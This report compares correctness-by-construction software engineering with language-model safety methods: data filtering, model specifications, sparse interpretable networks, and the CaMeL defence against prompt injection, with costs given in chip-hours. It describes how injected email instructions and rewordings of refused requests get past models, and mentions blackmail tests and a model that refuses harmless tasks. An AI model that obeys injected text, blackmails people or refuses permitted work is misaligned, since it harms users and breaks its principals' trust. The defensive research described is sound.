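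The developers' track record doesn't favour early training yet either. For a method with no previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 1 ÷ 2, which represents complete ignorance. SafeLM and similar models are small research projects, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work in a large commercial model. Post-training has a much longer record, but it includes the blackmail tests and the attack on PyPI.

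Data filtering leaves a training set that an auditor can check completely. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document that a word search flagged. An auditor with access to the remaining text could repeat the search and confirm that it flags nothing. Unlearning does not allow this check, because the model has already been trained on the unwanted documents.

A record of the training data also makes test results easier to interpret. A model that does badly on a virology exam after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it without showing it on the exam. Lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation if the record shows that the relevant text was never in the training data. The record and the exam score are then two fairly independent pieces of evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

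But the record shows only that the model did not learn from certain documents. The search may have missed other documents that use different words, and the model may still learn the missing subject quickly, as Rosati and colleagues showed.

Designing a network from the start to be easier to verify could in principle give much stronger evidence. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only when engineers design a system to suit it. Researchers have done this for image classifiers with certified training, which teaches a network to give correct answers that a tool can prove are stable.

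Ladner and colleagues describe several such networks, trained to recognise small photos in ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of the unaltered photos correctly, and a tool could prove that it would still classify 66.0% of the photos correctly after any pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photos correctly, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. Checking is also slow, with about 5% of 60,000 attempted proofs across six networks unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

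SafeLM and GRAM change what a model learns or where it stores what it learns, but neither uses anything like certified training or makes the model's answers easier to prove safe. To try certified training on a language model, a developer would first need a property that a tool could check. For photo recognition, it is enough to check that tiny changes to the image don't change the model's answer. A useful assistant, though, has to change its answer when a small change in the question matters.

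## Which correctness-by-construction practices carry over to trained models

Correctness by construction is a collection of separate practices, so language model developers can adopt some of them without the others. They still can't build a model the way Praxis built Tokeneer, because an algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights.

### Precise specification

The Tokeneer team specified its door station in about 100 pages of unambiguous mathematical notation. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the document in which a developer describes how the model should behave, but OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are both written in ordinary English.

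Anthropic chose this looseness deliberately. *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to an experienced professional trusted to use judgement instead of a rigid checklist. Anthropic accepts that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but objects that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It still keeps some "hard constraints" for things Claude should never do. OpenAI relies more on an order of authority among instructions, but also leaves room for interpretation. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the preamble should help resolve cases where it is unclear how the Model Spec applies.

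This looseness has measurable effects. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict, and found principles that contradict each other and passages open to several readings. Models broke their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find weak passages, although agreement doesn't show that a passage is sound. Attempts at proof exposed faults in the SHOLIS specification in a similar way.

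Developers can still test much of what these documents require. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, split eleven documents into 1,003 rules, then had a panel of three models decide which an assistant could keep or break in a single response. About 68% of the rules in the two companies' documents qualified, compared with 25% of those in financial conduct regulations, which mostly bind firms. Each test also needs a judge. When two other models regraded the same stored answers, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but a single model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale.

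*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats as specifications the 56 safety claims that companies made in their published reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test 29 of these claims, and the study's set of harmful requests covered only 17. The researchers then reworded requests that the models had refused. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply with the new wording, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. Those 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims that could be tested by looking for refusals.

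Precise specification carries over in part. A written standard lets outsiders catch a developer's false claims, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models do not yet fully follow it. But nobody can prove that a model meets a standard whose meaning depends on who is judging. Unlike Tokeneer's specification, a constitution can also be used to train the model. In the model spec midtraining experiments, explaining the reasons for a rule worked better for this than adding more detailed rules.

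### Small checked steps

Training already proceeds in small steps, since each batch of text changes the weights only slightly. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way and can test any of them.

In the Praxis method, a check on a design step shows that the new version still meets the guarantees of the previous one. Testing a model checkpoint shows only how that checkpoint answered, and further training may change its answers unexpectedly. For example, when Tice and colleagues continued training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs during midtraining, it seemed to become better behaved, and they have no clear explanation for this.

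The most important tests also don't work on early checkpoints. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that their models would be familiar with the test format. A checkpoint from before that stage might score badly because the format was unfamiliar. And researchers can't test whether a model would misuse tools until it can use them.

Checkpoints are mainly useful because they let a developer find roughly when a fault appeared and go back to before it. If a team saves a copy of the model every 50 billion tokens and finds a fault at 500 billion that was absent at 450 billion, it can change the data and repeat only the last 50 billion tokens. This practice carries over in part, because it helps locate faults but can't rule them out.

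### Early removal of defects

Chapman wants engineers to remove defects as soon as possible after introducing them. Data filtering acts even sooner, because it removes a document before the model can learn from it. A simple word search can find the dangerous material at that point, but after training the same knowledge is somewhere in billions of weights, where it is harder to find.

Filtering training data is only partly like fixing a bug, because the removed documents can also be useful. Changing a mistaken "and" to "or" in a program loses nothing of value, but removing virology papers also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Filtering also does much less to shape a model's habits than adding good examples does. The practice of removing problems early therefore carries over well for specialised knowledge but badly for behaviour.

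The related Praxis principle of saying everything only once does not carry over to trained models. A model learns a lesson from many examples of it in different forms, so Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents about well-behaved AIs for each of 2,671 test questions.

### A restricted language

SPARK makes analysis possible by banning expressions whose meaning depends on the compiler. A neural network doesn't have that problem because, rounding aside, its weights and the text so far determine the probability of each possible next word. But people lack a way to connect this arithmetic with anything they care about, such as donor records. In an ordinary network, one neuron responds to many unrelated things, and one idea involves many neurons.

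In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks easier to read by training small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. The team then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one.

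One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one signal detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later layer locates the detected mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The circuits still did their tasks when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average activity, and performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuits. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

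Gao and colleagues also predicted a fault by reading a circuit. The model measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. SPARK's tools likewise find faults in a design before a user runs into them.

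A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes it worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the best models.

Even the small models are not fully readable. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, ideas were still partly spread across nodes that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

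So this practice carries over only to small models at present. Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding use, training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. In a first test, they linked two such models and changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type. This result is encouraging but far from explaining why a model would deceive someone.

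### A small trusted part

The HACMS engineers left the helicopter's camera software insecure and relied on a small verified barrier around it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. It protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model obeys them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and tests it on newer models. Suppose an employee asks the charity's assistant to summarise this week's emails from the printing firm and send the summary to the manager.

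1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It stores the emails where the planning model cannot see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the charity's policies allow it to go to that recipient.

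If an email contains an instruction to send the donor file to a stranger, it may cause the second model to write a bad summary. But the program contains no step that sends the donor file, and nothing in an email can add one. This guarantee depends on the interpreter, which engineers can inspect and test like any other program, and not on how either model was trained.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the downside on MultiAgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In these tests, one agent assigns work to several specialist agents, and each agent has its own CaMeL layer with no extra data policies.

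| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable's scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. With those tasks left out, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second set of tasks, in industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%. Most failures happened because the planning model must write the whole program before anyone has seen the data. If an email shows that another step is needed, the program cannot add it.

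GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced its ability somewhat with no measured gain in security. The guarantee is still valuable because it covers attacks that the testers did not try. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model they faced.

The few attacks that still worked all exploited cases where one agent treated text as untrusted data but then passed it to another agent as part of an instruction. A guarantee that holds for each agent therefore may not hold for the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data between agents through a separate channel. After that, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5's score on MultiAgentDojo fell further, to 66.0%.

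Similar designs reduce performance by very different amounts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that labels data as secret or untrusted. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the original single-agent version of the test, and its extra machinery alone reduced performance by 6.3%. In *SPA* (2026), turning on a comparable check blocked the four attacks out of 949 that had still succeeded without it, but reduced task completion from 53% to 29%.

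Relying on a small trusted part is the practice that carries over best, and a developer can apply it to a finished model. CaMeL's protective layer is correct by construction in the sense that engineers design it around a stated property, even though it is added after training. But that property is narrow, because CaMeL does not check whether an answer is harmful and assumes that the planning model's program is meant to do what the user asked. A planning model could instead write a blackmail threat into its program, and only a suitable policy would stop it.

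### Why defect density has no counterpart

Praxis could report 0.04 defects per thousand lines because it had defined both "defect" and "line". Chapman defines a defect as an error in something already delivered or formally under change control, and a formal specification sets out the expected behaviour. A model's constitution is a poor substitute for such a specification, since two judges reading the same answers would count different numbers of errors.

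A model also has no lines to count, and its weights are a poor substitute. Suppose two models give harmful answers to the same 50 requests, and one has 7 billion weights and the other 70 billion. The rates would be

50 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.1 per billion weights,

50 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.71 per billion weights.

The larger model would look ten times better while behaving identically.

Defects in a trained model are just as difficult to count. The log fault in Tokeneer was one wrong word in one file, but a model that complies with 24 out of 300 harmful requests may have 24 separate gaps in its training or one general tendency to comply. Nobody can determine which by identifying the faulty weights, because the model also uses those weights for other tasks.

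That also makes a correction risky. A SPARK programmer can use the program's annotations to work out which other parts a change might affect. Someone who retrains a model has no such guide, and a narrow change can have wide effects, as in emergent misalignment. For a model, the failure rate in a stated kind of use, with a stated judge, is a more suitable measure than defect density, and it should be measured again after every change. Defect density still makes sense for conventional parts such as CaMeL's interpreter, in which researchers have already found one flaw that can make it treat some untrusted data as trusted.

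### What each stage costs

Two research teams worked with models of the same size, 6.9 billion parameters, and the same amount of ordinary text, so their costs are roughly comparable. Tice and colleagues put one run of pretraining and midtraining, 550 billion tokens in all, at about 20,000 hours on a single H100 chip. That gives

20,000 ÷ 550 ≈ 36 chip-hours per billion tokens.

For filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used 80 chips for about a day and a half:

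80 × 36 hours = 2,880 chip-hours.

The other costs in the table are estimates based on the same rate per token for every stage. Ability is the average score on general tests after fine-tuning, and losses are relative to the ordinary model.

| What the developer does | Text the model trains on | Chip-hours | Ability lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrains and midtrains an ordinary model | 550 billion tokens | 20,000 | None (the baseline) |
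| Filters out dangerous biology first | No extra text | 2,880 extra | None observed |
| Adds good documents throughout | 5.5 billion extra | 200 extra | 4 points |
| Repeats midtraining with good documents | 50 billion | 1,800 | 2 points |
| Adds good documents in a short final stage | 1 billion | 36 | 2 points |
| Fine-tunes on example conversations | About 4 billion | 145 | Not measured separately |

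The table leaves out salaries, testing, the cost of having other models write the documents, and the preference training that followed fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, so their results cannot show how much it reduced ability. The losses recorded in *Safety Tax* suggest that it sometimes does. The differences of 2 and 4 points may be partly due to chance.

Filtering probably doesn't need as many as 2,880 chip-hours. The classifier uses 0.83% as much computing as training does, equivalent to only about 170 chip-hours, so a better-organised filter might take far less time.

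A developer who wants five filtered versions of a model would need five training runs, or 100,000 chip-hours at this size. GRAM, the modular method that Roland and colleagues tested, would need about a fifth as many chip-hours.

### When a hazard turns up late

Boehm's claim that early fixes are much cheaper holds for data filtering, provided that the developer knows about the hazard in advance. The pretraining run has to happen anyway, so removing a subject beforehand adds only the 2,880 chip-hours for the filter. If the subject turns out to be dangerous after pretraining, the developer must filter the text, repeat the run and fine-tune again:

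2,880 + 20,000 + 145 ≈ 23,000 chip-hours,

or eight times as much. With a filter that cost only 170 chip-hours, the ratio would be about 120.

The rule that safety must be built in from the beginning doesn't hold for behaviour. Adding good documents throughout pretraining takes about 200 extra chip-hours. Tice and colleagues got most of the same benefit by adding them in a short final stage and then fine-tuning, which takes 36 + 145 = 181 chip-hours. If a developer discovers the bad behaviour after pretraining, starting again would take more than 100 times as much compute as this late repair. Insisting on a fresh start would then waste money unless building safety in early produced something the late repair could not, such as the more durable values that Minder and colleagues observed.

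Dangerous knowledge is harder to deal with late in development, because unlearning takes little compute but is easy to undo, and GRAM covers only the subjects the developer chose before training.

A developer unsure whether a subject will need filtering could filter it in advance as a precaution. Using 2,880 chip-hours now to avoid using 23,000 later is worthwhile if the chance of needing the filter is more than about one in eight. This calculation leaves out what legitimate users lose when the model doesn't know the subject.

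The urgency of the repair depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs its own model can block the subject with outside filters for a few months, then remove text about it from the training data before pretraining the next model. If it was going to pretrain that model anyway, discovering the hazard late adds little to its computing costs. A developer that has published its weights can also remove the text before training its next release, but people can keep using the copies they already have.
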